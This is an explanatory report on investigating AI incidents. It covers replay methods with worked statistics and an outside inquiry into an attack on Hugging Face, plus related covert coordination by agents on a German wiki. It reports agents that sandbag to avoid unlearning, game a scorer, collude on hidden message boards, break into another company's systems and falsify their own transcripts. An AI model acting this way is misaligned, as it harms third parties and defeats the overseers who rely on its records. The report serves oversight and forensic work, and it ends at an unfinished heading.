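The presence of a statement in a chain of thought is usually stronger evidence than its absence. If an agent restates a freeze on changes just before breaking it, compaction had not removed the rule from its context. If it sets out a plan and then carries out the steps in order, the plan is good evidence of how it proceeded. In the guessing game, whether Kimi K2 Thinking considered cheating in its first block of reasoning was a very good predictor of whether it cheated. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.92.

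An agent's failure to mention an influence is much weaker evidence than a mention. Suppose investigators think it equally likely that a planted instruction did or did not influence an agent. Suppose also that the model mentions such an influence 25% of the time when it exists, and never when it doesn't. If the model doesn't mention it, the probability of influence falls only from 50% to 43%.

Investigators who can run the model can test whether its written reasoning affected the outcome. *Lie to Me* recounts how researchers have shortened chains of thought, reworded them or inserted mistakes to see what changed. Singh and colleagues used a related method on DeepSeek R1, in a scenario where the model often concealed that an earlier copy of itself had tampered with a test. Whenever R1 began to write about the earlier copy's identity, they made it generate a different sentence. The deception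 rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so those sentences contributed to the deception, but most of it persisted without them.

### How to replay an incident

Replay means running the same or a similar model again under reconstructed conditions to see how often the behaviour recurs. AI Investigations distinguishes three things to examine: the original session, a reconstruction of it, and clean instances of the model. A replay could proceed as follows:

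1. Copy the original session and put no new questions to it, because each question becomes part of its context.
2. Build a reconstruction with the same model version, settings, instructions, tools and files, and the same conversation up to a point before the harmful action. Replace real services with harmless stand-ins so that the agent can't repeat the damage.
3. Run the reconstruction many times without changes, to find how often the behaviour recurs.
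4. Run clean copies of the model on an ordinary version of the task, without the history of the incident. If they also misbehave, the tendency doesn't depend on that history.
5. Change one condition in the reconstruction, then run it the same number of times.
6. Read the reasoning from the changed runs to check that the change had the intended effect.
7. Report the number of runs and the rate for each condition.

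Replaying an incident can show that an alarming first impression was wrong. Singh and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 a maths test, with a document warning that a model scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning" instead of being deployed. Both models sometimes scored badly on purpose, which looked like self-preservation. But R1's reasoning suggested that it was unsure whether the user wanted a low score. When the researchers made clear in the materials that the user did not, R1's rate of deliberate failure fell from 60.5% to 4.2%, and o3's from 31.6% to zero.

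Step 6 mattered in that case. The researchers had also tried only adding a sentence saying they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability, and R1 still failed deliberately in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning showed that it had read the sentence but decided the warning mattered more. Someone who looked only at the rate might have wrongly concluded that confusion was a minor cause.

Changing the wording to test one influence can also introduce another. When the researchers presented the guessing game as a casual pastime instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual wording also led the model to look for a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating and made the effect of the change look smaller than it was.

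A strong cause can hide a weaker one. Moving the company in the fundraising test from Myanmar to Sweden barely changed how often the model warned investors (65% against 59%). After the researchers removed several stronger influences, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Investigators should therefore test some changes together as well as one at a time.

Much of this work can be automated. Anthropic has built a pipeline that samples 30 responses to each prompt and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt, to explain the behaviour. People still need to check its conclusions, since AI tools that analyse evidence make mistakes.

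### An example with 40 runs in each condition

Suppose the investigators of the forwarded file recover the text of the web page and find a hidden instruction in it to send files to an outside address. They run the reconstruction 40 times with the original page and 40 times with only that instruction removed. The agent sends the file in 18 runs with the instruction (45%) and in 6 without it (15%).

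Both rates are uncertain. Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion that suits small samples, run from 31% to 60% with the instruction and from 7% to 29% without it. For the difference between two rates, a common approximation to the 95% interval is:

*(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of runs. The difference is 30 percentage points, give or take 19, so the instruction raises the rate by somewhere between 11 and 49 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. With 160 runs in each condition and the same rates, the margin would halve to about 9.5 points.

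A single run in each condition would have been nearly useless. If the true rates are 45% and 15%, one pair of runs has a 38% chance of showing the expected contrast, a 54% chance of showing no difference, and an 8% chance of showing the reverse.

The agent sometimes sent the file without the instruction, so it might have sent it in the original incident even if the instruction had been absent. If the instruction never stops the agent from sending the file, about two-thirds of the cases where it sent the file with the instruction present (30 of the 45 percentage points) would not have happened without it. With only 40 runs in each condition, that share could be anywhere from about 25% to 85%. The report should give the two counts and this range so that readers can judge how strong the evidence is.

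### What can go wrong with a replay

The developer may have changed or withdrawn the model, and without model version attestation investigators may not be able to tell. A related model is a risky substitute because it may behave differently. In the fundraising test, Kimi K2.5 often warned the investors, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. If investigators have to use a different version, they should report the result as applying to that version.

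Part of the context may also be missing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other things that can affect a replay, including the inference settings, the random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices), the contents of the retrieval store and the state of the tools. If any of these records is lost, investigators can try several plausible replacements. If the agent misbehaves in 5% of runs with one replacement and 60% with another, the result depends on the missing record, which the replay can't recover.

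What investigators learn from rerunning a session also depends on where they restart it. In the guessing game, runs split early into two groups, one in which the agent cheated about 80% of the time and another in which it rarely did. Restarting from the beginning shows how often runs end up in the first group, while restarting just before the harmful action shows only what the agent does once a run is already there.

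Random variation also gives companies an excuse to dismiss an incident as a freak result that nobody can reproduce. Measuring how often the behaviour occurs over many runs rebuts this better than reproducing it once. If the behaviour doesn't recur in 40 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 7.5%, by the 3/*n* rule.

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In the study by Gema and colleagues, 11 of the 15 models showed signs of recognising a test in under 5% of runs in every condition, but Kimi K2.6 showed them in 14.1% of runs in one condition. Excluding those runs barely changed the main result. Singh and colleagues likewise found that the model behaved nearly identically in the fundraising test whether or not it remarked that the situation seemed artificial.

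Both groups could count only the runs in which the model mentioned suspecting a test, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that suspects a test has more reason to behave well than badly, so a low rate of misbehaviour in a replay is less convincing than a high one. Investigators can make the replay more realistic, for example by adding ordinary-looking files and accounts, and see whether the rate changes.

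### Records the agent could alter

Replay depends on the records used to build it, some of which the agent may have been able to change. *When the AI lies to its own logs* (Fortuna, 2026) calls a log that the agent can write to an "untrusted witness". Even without deliberate falsification, an agent that summarises its own work can leave out a failed step by mistake, and the summary will look just as tidy as a complete one.

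Investigators can start by listing who could write to each record: the agent, the software around it, or an outside service. An agent with administrator rights at an email service may have been able to change that service's records too.

Investigators can then check each log for actions missing from the other, because the agent's log may omit an action, as in Zhao's example of the missing email, or include one that never happened. Agreement between the logs is reassuring only if the outside service observed the actions itself rather than copying its entries from the agent's software.

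Logs kept outside the AI system show its actions but not its reasons. A mail server's log can show that a file left the company, but the only record of why may be text that the agent wrote.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that an international standard for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft ballot in August. Automatic logs will help investigators check an agent's account only if operators store them where the agent can't change them. In Lemkin's case, database logs and backups could show when the deletion happened and whether the invented user records were already there. If the logs and backups survive, Replit probably holds them.

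## What did the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack show?

OpenAI likewise held nearly all the records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but it let three outsiders read many of them. On 26 August, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, published a 91-page report with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They describe in unusual detail the mistakes they made and the evidence they lacked, so other investigators can learn from their methods as well as their findings.

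### The attack

On 7 July OpenAI started running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. In an estimated 30–40% of the programs, the flaw could not be used to reach the flag, so many agents had an impossible task. The test's designers had not intended this.

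OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared an internal store of software packages. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started a message board inside the store. About 1,200 agents used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Agents broke into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 took part in the attack. Early on 12 July many of them stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

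OpenAI was slow to learn of its own role. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts a conference talk in which the company said it found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, which Hugging Face had already done. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and announced the outside assessment eight days later.

### The terms of the inquiry

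The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. OpenAI first gave them two days at its San Francisco offices, then invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for a total of six days. According to The Indian Express, they could study the agents' logs only while in the building.

The agreement covered seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had proposed the day before for incidents of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the other, which was about the test itself.

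| Question | Answer | Main limit on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, HPIM, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model | A few agents running other models may be missing |
| What instructions did they have? | ExploitGym tasks, with an order to use only the given flaw | Agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions |
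| What did they do, and in what order? | A day-by-day timeline | Most of the times are estimates |
| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted to learn how the test would score them | An AI model classified the motives |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | Subtle concealment would be hard to find |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, in projects that involved hundreds of agents | It is unclear how much the coordination helped them |
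| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating | Nobody could rerun HPIM on a corrected test |

OpenAI also set the start date as 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to the software store, and the end date as 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, in which an agent comes across an earlier message board.

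OpenAI no longer had that board. The agents' heavy use of the store had caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, and the switch erased every message in the old one. A snapshot taken beforehand would have preserved evidence of how agents had organised themselves in the weeks before the attack.

The investigators could not run HPIM, the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant the investigators could not replay any of the attack, for example to test whether a clearer warning would have prevented it.

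The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It removed some details of how it had trained and used HPIM. Their private report had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw chains of thought, but OpenAI limited them to 30, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and marked them as paraphrases.

The first page states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers can't check this, but other inquiries could usefully include a similar statement, because it puts on record whether the people who saw the removed text thought it mattered.

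METR took no payment for the work, but the investigators accepted free credits to analyse the evidence with OpenAI's models. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

### How OpenAI selected the transcripts

During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, about 285 in total. Its staff had searched for signs of the intrusion's steps, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used.

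Because the results come from a keyword search, they can't show what share of agents joined the attack. They may also leave out agents that helped plan the cheating but never interacted with Hugging Face.

For the third visit, OpenAI instead looked for contact with the message board by searching ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address. It found 1,196 matching transcripts, 1,074 from HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

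An agent could use the board without attacking anyone, so the investigators could count how many of its users joined the attack. They identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them took part.

That figure describes agents that had found the board and stayed on it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the board. An agent that cheated alone, or accepted that its task was impossible, would not be in either set, so the figure doesn't show how HPIM usually behaved.

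### What changed between the visits

The investigators drafted a report after each visit, and an appendix records how their understanding developed.

| Visit | Evidence | State of the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts, and the full message board only late on the last day | No confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to decode the board and trace its messages | A better grasp of how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
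| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A detailed history of the agents' joint projects and of who had organised them |

The word "PHASEONE", which appeared often in the agents' messages, was an agent's name, but until their third visit the investigators thought it was a stage in a large project. The name usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one agent. With the larger set, they could trace almost any message to its author, and they found that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout.

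The investigators made a third visit because they had measured the gaps in their data. On 3 August they had sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, and offered to publish without that data as long as they could state the limitation. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying that it would take substantial extra time to reconstruct.

During the second visit, the investigators drew a random sample of messages and identified 15 about the attack. They could find the author of only three in their transcripts. With so few messages, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the investigators' transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then offered them a more complete set.

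If the investigators had published after their second visit, their report would have missed most of the activity. Even the third visit may not have been enough. Cotra told The Indian Express that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day there. Since an important conclusion changed that late, further work might well change others.

### What Cotra had wrong at the start

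Cotra later listed five things that had surprised her. About 1,200 separate agents had used the board, when she had expected a few, or perhaps one agent and its helpers. The agents also had several active message boards. She had read that they were "leaving notes" for each other, but thought this might be a garbled reference to compaction summaries.

She had also assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. She had not foreseen that agents would risk failing their own tasks to help others, or that they would work so hard to alter the records of their activity. The agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts.

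Her mistake about the agents' aim matters most, because the public explanation when she began was that they wanted to steal answers. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. This was a reasonable reading of their actions on Hugging Face's servers, where many of them did look for solutions.

The message board showed that most of the agents were instead looking for information about the scoring program so that they could fool it. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already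 had.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the agents were mainly looking for answers, keeping solutions off outside websites might have removed their reason to attack. It would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to defeat the scorer.

### How strong is the evidence about motive?

For the report, an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. It judged that around 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its source code, and that roughly 30% were mainly trying to get task solutions or other agents' transcripts.

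It also labelled every motive each agent had expressed, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 of the 100 and an interest in solutions or transcripts in 89. At least 86 agents had therefore expressed both, so the split between 60% and 30% depends on which motive a model classified as coming first.

The investigators did not have time to inspect these classifications in detail. They also warn that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want other agents' transcripts so it could copy a solution or see how the scorer had treated them. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

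The figures may not hold for the whole attack, because agents that joined in the busiest hour may have differed from those that started it or joined later. The agents from that hour had also been reading a board full of messages about the attack, so the reasons they wrote down may partly repeat what other agents had told them. With 100 agents, chance alone could put the 60% anywhere between about 50% and 69%, and misclassification could easily cause a larger error.

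The order of events is better evidence than the percentages. Agents could already produce the flags before any of them broke into Hugging Face, and they spent much of the time in between working on ways to fool the scorer, which simple theft of answers doesn't explain.

The transcripts also show fairly clearly that many agents knew the attack was outside their task, because they wrote that it was. One noted this and then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

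### How complete were the records?

To measure the larger set's coverage, the investigators randomly selected 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had sent between 7 and 13 July. They told an analysis agent to find the exact point in a transcript where another agent had written each message.

It succeeded for 93 of them. For six more it identified an agent in the set that had probably written the message, or a script that had sent it, but could not find the action itself. Some transcripts ended too early, and in other cases the agent's working environment had reset and wiped its recent history. One message could not be matched to any agent. (The detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.)

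The investigators concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample supports these estimates, but less precisely than their wording suggests. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 95% to nearly 100% for the share of messages written by agents in the set, and about 86% to 97% for the share captured in the transcripts.

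The test also can't show how much the agents communicated outside the board, because OpenAI chose the transcripts for mentioning the board and the investigators checked them against messages from that same board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the software store. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. They knew that agents had also shared files on outside services and through Hugging Face datasets.

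A random sample of messages also overrepresents agents that wrote a lot. An agent that read the board for days and posted only once would almost never appear in the sample, even if it played an important part in the attack.

Other gaps made the order of events uncertain. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, and the median error was 12 seconds. But known times tend to cluster, which made the test easier than the real task, and one prediction was still about nine hours off. The timeline is therefore reliable about which day something happened, but less reliable about which of two agents acted first.

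OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it, which would have let them delete or edit messages. The investigators saw failed attempts to do this and thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check.

### Analysis by a model that took part in the attack

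Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average were 2 million, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours for one transcript and about 65 working years for all 1,300. The investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often directed many sub-agents. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

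The agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, and a later search specifically for those records still missed cases that the investigators knew about.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk told The Indian Express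 that the main fault of the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous".

This fault is more worrying than random error because it biases many findings in the same direction. The investigators warn that their examples may present the agents' reasoning too charitably or overstate the agents' achievements and coordination. The analysis agents were influenced by the story that came with the evidence, as people were in the experiments on bias.

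GPT-5.6 Sol might also have deliberately deceived the investigators. It had taken part in the attack and cooperated with other agents in activity it had recognised as unwanted. Reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect those agents. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected any.

The investigators used the analysis agents anyway because, without them, the inquiry would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They said they were less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They checked what they could by reading many messages and selected parts of many transcripts themselves, but they did not have time to read much of the final analysis from three of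 the 12 searches.

The errors don't affect every finding equally. The message counts come mostly from searches for fixed patterns of text, which someone with the data could repeat without relying on a model's judgement. The figure of 700 attackers does depend on a model's judgement of what counted as taking part, but so many agents took part that the number would still be large after correcting a moderate error. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the least secure, because it depends on the analysis agents having recognised deception, and they are known to have missed or excused some.

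A model from another developer could have checked a sample of the results. OpenAI might have refused to send its raw transcripts to a competitor, but the investigators could perhaps have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers. They could also have mixed in known cases of deception to test the analysis agents.

### Scope and independence

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. Much of that break-in happened after 13 July, a period for which outsiders have only OpenAI's account and whatever traces the agents left in public.

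Shlegeris leads the organisation that Greenblatt works for, so the complaint does not come from a rival. It concerns the questions that OpenAI excluded, so even perfect answers to the investigators' seven questions would not have addressed it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, objected to the general practice. She argued that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property, so AI companies could allow inspections too. Her argument is relevant to proposals for compulsory access.

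OpenAI's control over the text and over future invitations raises a different concern, which the investigators address in a footnote. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stand by their substantive claims.

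The investigators changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to comments from OpenAI. To their credit, they disclosed this, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. Still, the investigators don't appear to have been protecting the company. Their findings include hundreds of agents attacking another firm, records that the agents had falsified, and a test full of impossible tasks. When the investigators showed that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied more, although it could have let them publish a weaker report.

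The terms of the inquiry probably limited it more than any pressure on its wording did. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Indian Express that the company had invited the researchers and supported publication of their report, and that the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry". The company said it would use what it had learned to better support future independent investigations, but it did not promise to let outsiders choose the questions or the dates.

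### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts it at 37 pages, well under half the length of the outside report. OpenAI's report covers the whole two months of the incident in less depth and includes several subjects that the outside investigators had agreed not to cover.

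The most important of these is what OpenAI knew beforehand. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the company described the incident as much as a failure of alignment as of security. These admissions are more credible than claims in OpenAI's favour because they go against its interests, but they don't show whether the list of missed signs is complete.

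The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed by OpenAI's report. He thought it offered one important new fact and some sensible plans for repairs, but left the main questions mostly unanswered and showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He found the outside report far more revealing about how the agents had reasoned and worked together.

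Neither report is an independent check on the other. OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigators' work, so where the reports agree, they may rely on the same analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover confirming its claims.

The two reports even appear to use different names for the same model. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the internal research model behind most of the activity "IM1". This is presumably HPIM, since both reports describe an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release, but readers have to make that connection themselves.

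OpenAI also claims in its report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators thought OpenAI's filters for hacking requests, which were switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. They did not test this because their agreement did not cover how well the safeguards work. OpenAI could let outsiders check the claim by running the same safeguards over the 1,300 transcripts it has already shown them.

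## What can be learned without the developer's cooperation?

Outsiders have several sources that a developer doesn't control. Nine days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd et al., 2026) described another large group of agents misusing the public internet. The researchers found this group without OpenAI's help, and neither report had explicitly mentioned its activity.

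| Source | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' logs | What happened on the victim's systems, and when | They rarely identify the model or its reasons |
| Records of other services, such as web hosts | Which accounts and network addresses someone used | Anyone can rent an address |
| Public traces, such as posts, code and links | What an agent wrote or prepared to run | They may not show whether it worked |
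| Archived pages and edit histories | What a page contained before someone changed it | Nobody may have saved the page that matters |
| Staff and whistleblowers | What people inside the company knew and decided | Outsiders can't easily check an unnamed person's account |
| Documents that a court orders a company to produce | Internal messages, contracts and decisions | They require a lawsuit, and the court may keep them confidential |
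| Tests of the public model | How that model behaves in similar conditions | The incident may have involved a different model |

The last limit is severe in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI never released HPIM, the model behind most of the attack. Outsiders could test GPT-5.6 Sol, which the other agents used, but only with its public safeguards on.

### What Hugging Face learned from its own logs

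When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it did not know whose agents were responsible. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company described many thousands of actions by an autonomous agent framework, apparently built on a security research tool, but wrote that the model was "still not known". The guess about the tool was close, since the agents were taking a hacking test. Hugging Face later published a timeline reconstructing about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

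Its analysts first tried to study the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the analysts instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An organisation that may have to investigate an attack should probably have an open-weight model ready.

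### Attack code recovered from public links

On 25 September, eight researchers published a large collection of the attackers' code in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Three of them, Alex Forman, Mishka Kharlov and Will Tom, work at Parse, a startup that converts websites into data for developers. The others include Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research and two authors of the earlier report on the message board.

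On 11 September, the Parse staff learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June, so they searched public services that scan web links. They came across about a dozen shortened links, each leading to a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link. When joined and decoded, the fragments formed a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network.

The researchers then scanned millions of links from the period of the attack and wrote programs to follow the chains. Within two weeks they had decoded over 80,000 payloads, mostly scripts that agents had prepared to run. Some payloads were encrypted, and their keys appeared only in other chains.

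Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched material from its own investigation. The match is good evidence that the scripts are genuine, because Hugging Face had collected its copies separately. It already knew that the agents had used link shorteners, and it had revoked the exposed access keys in July, but it had not known about this list of links, which had stayed public for over two months. The company also said that it already had all of these payloads. Readers can't check this, and the victim of a break-in has some reason to claim that it missed nothing.

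A recovered script shows what an agent intended to do, or at least prepared to do. It doesn't show that the script ran, that the target carried out its commands, or that the agent received anything in return. The summary in Swarm traces lists searching Hugging Face's internal Slack, a workplace messaging service, among the agents' actions. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes only attempts to search and download private Slack messages, and adds that it is not clear whether they succeeded. Hugging Face could check its Slack records to settle this.

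Some traces show that an agent's attempt succeeded. The public data included Hugging Face access keys, and an agent could not have posted a real key without first obtaining it.

The 80,000 payloads can't be compared directly with the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline, because an agent may have saved ten versions of a script and run one of them, or none. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the company missed most of the attack.

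Code is also weak evidence of motive. One agent referred to server resources and credentials as "LOOT", which sounds malicious, but hackers use the same word in practice exercises. The agent's chain of thought might show whether it believed it was attacking a real company.

### The German wiki

Most of the roughly 18,000 posts that Von Arx and colleagues found were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the past decade. The agents had a timed task that involved looking up information on the web. Many had received identical questions, and they used the wiki to share answers, although they were supposed to read websites without writing to them.

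The earliest attempted edit the researchers found was on 11 May 2026, on a wiki other than DseWiki. Agents first posted on DseWiki on 24 May and made around 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.

The researchers began looking for such activity because OpenAI had admitted that its agents had reached the open internet. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers used a language model to imitate the agents and suggest where they might have gone. Imitating agents this way can only produce a lead, but in this case the wiki had public records that could confirm it.

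Those records also helped the researchers work out whose agents wrote the posts. The table compares three explanations, with judgements about what each would predict.

| Trace | OpenAI's own agents | A customer's agents running on OpenAI models | Someone imitating OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Plausible | Plausible | Expected |
| 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses | Expected | Plausible | Plausible |
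| ChatGPT's page-fetching tool usually requested the same pages within minutes | Expected | Expected | Possible with effort |
| Over 3,700 self-given names in six weeks | Expected | Unlikely, because of the cost | Unlikely |
| Visits from OpenAI's network addresses from 21 June, a day before the edits stopped | Expected | Plausible, if OpenAI caught a customer and cut it off | Unlikely |

The names are the weakest evidence, because anyone can choose a name and a model can misstate its origin. The requests from ChatGPT's tool are much stronger evidence, since OpenAI publishes the addresses the tool uses. But the requests don't show whether an agent was OpenAI's or a customer's.

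Thirteen of the visiting addresses belong to blocks registered to OpenAI, and the researchers attributed another 42 to its employees. The visits suggest that people at OpenAI had found the wiki, and the timing suggests that they stopped the agents. But a company might do the same if a customer were misusing its models, so the visits do not establish whether OpenAI or a customer was running the agents. The best evidence that it was not a customer is the scale of the activity and the hacking techniques that some agents tried, which OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked.

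OpenAI has since largely settled the question. It first told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*). After Reuters published the story, OpenAI confirmed the incident (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*) and called it an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed. The European Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

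The agents were therefore almost certainly OpenAI's. It is less clear which model they ran on, whether OpenAI's intervention stopped them, and whether they were in training or in a test. The last question matters because training could have rewarded the cheating and made it more likely in future, whereas cheating in a test would mainly have distorted the results.

Von Arx and colleagues can't answer it because they saw only what the agents wrote on the wiki. They had neither the chain of thought nor any training records.

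OpenAI did not say what it had known about the wiki or when it learned of it. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial did not cover other executives. The wiki's logs support the employees' account of the timing, since visits from OpenAI's addresses began more than ten weeks before the story appeared, but the logs contain nothing about pressure on staff.

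Volunteers soon found more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the number at 12 within five days of the first report, with agent activity both before and after the dates that report covered. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had targeted several other websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's. DT Next reported that OpenAI expected to need months to verify the cases and notify those affected.

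Secondary accounts of the case contain mistakes. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated entry, dates the activity to spring 2024, two years too early. The wiki's own edit history is a better source for a timeline.

### The unidentified operator in the Matplotlib case

Outsiders had far less to work with in the Matplotlib case, and in June 2026 AI Investigations still classed the attribution as "blocked".

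The DseWiki agents left thousands of edits, with network addresses that the researchers could match to a company. The Matplotlib agent published its post under its own persona and ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install at home, so knowing which software it used hardly narrows the search. Even identifying the underlying model would only point to a developer with many customers.

AI Investigations calls attribution in this case "structurally impossible", which seems too strong. The site where the agent proposed its code change, the host of its post and the provider of its model may all have login or payment records. They probably wouldn't give those records to a volunteer, and may delete them before anyone with legal authority asks.

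If someone claims to be the operator, investigators should ask for proof, such as control of the agent's accounts or a session record that matches the public timestamps. Even the real operator would have a reason to say that the agent acted alone, so investigators would still need to check the operator's records.

### Which traces survive

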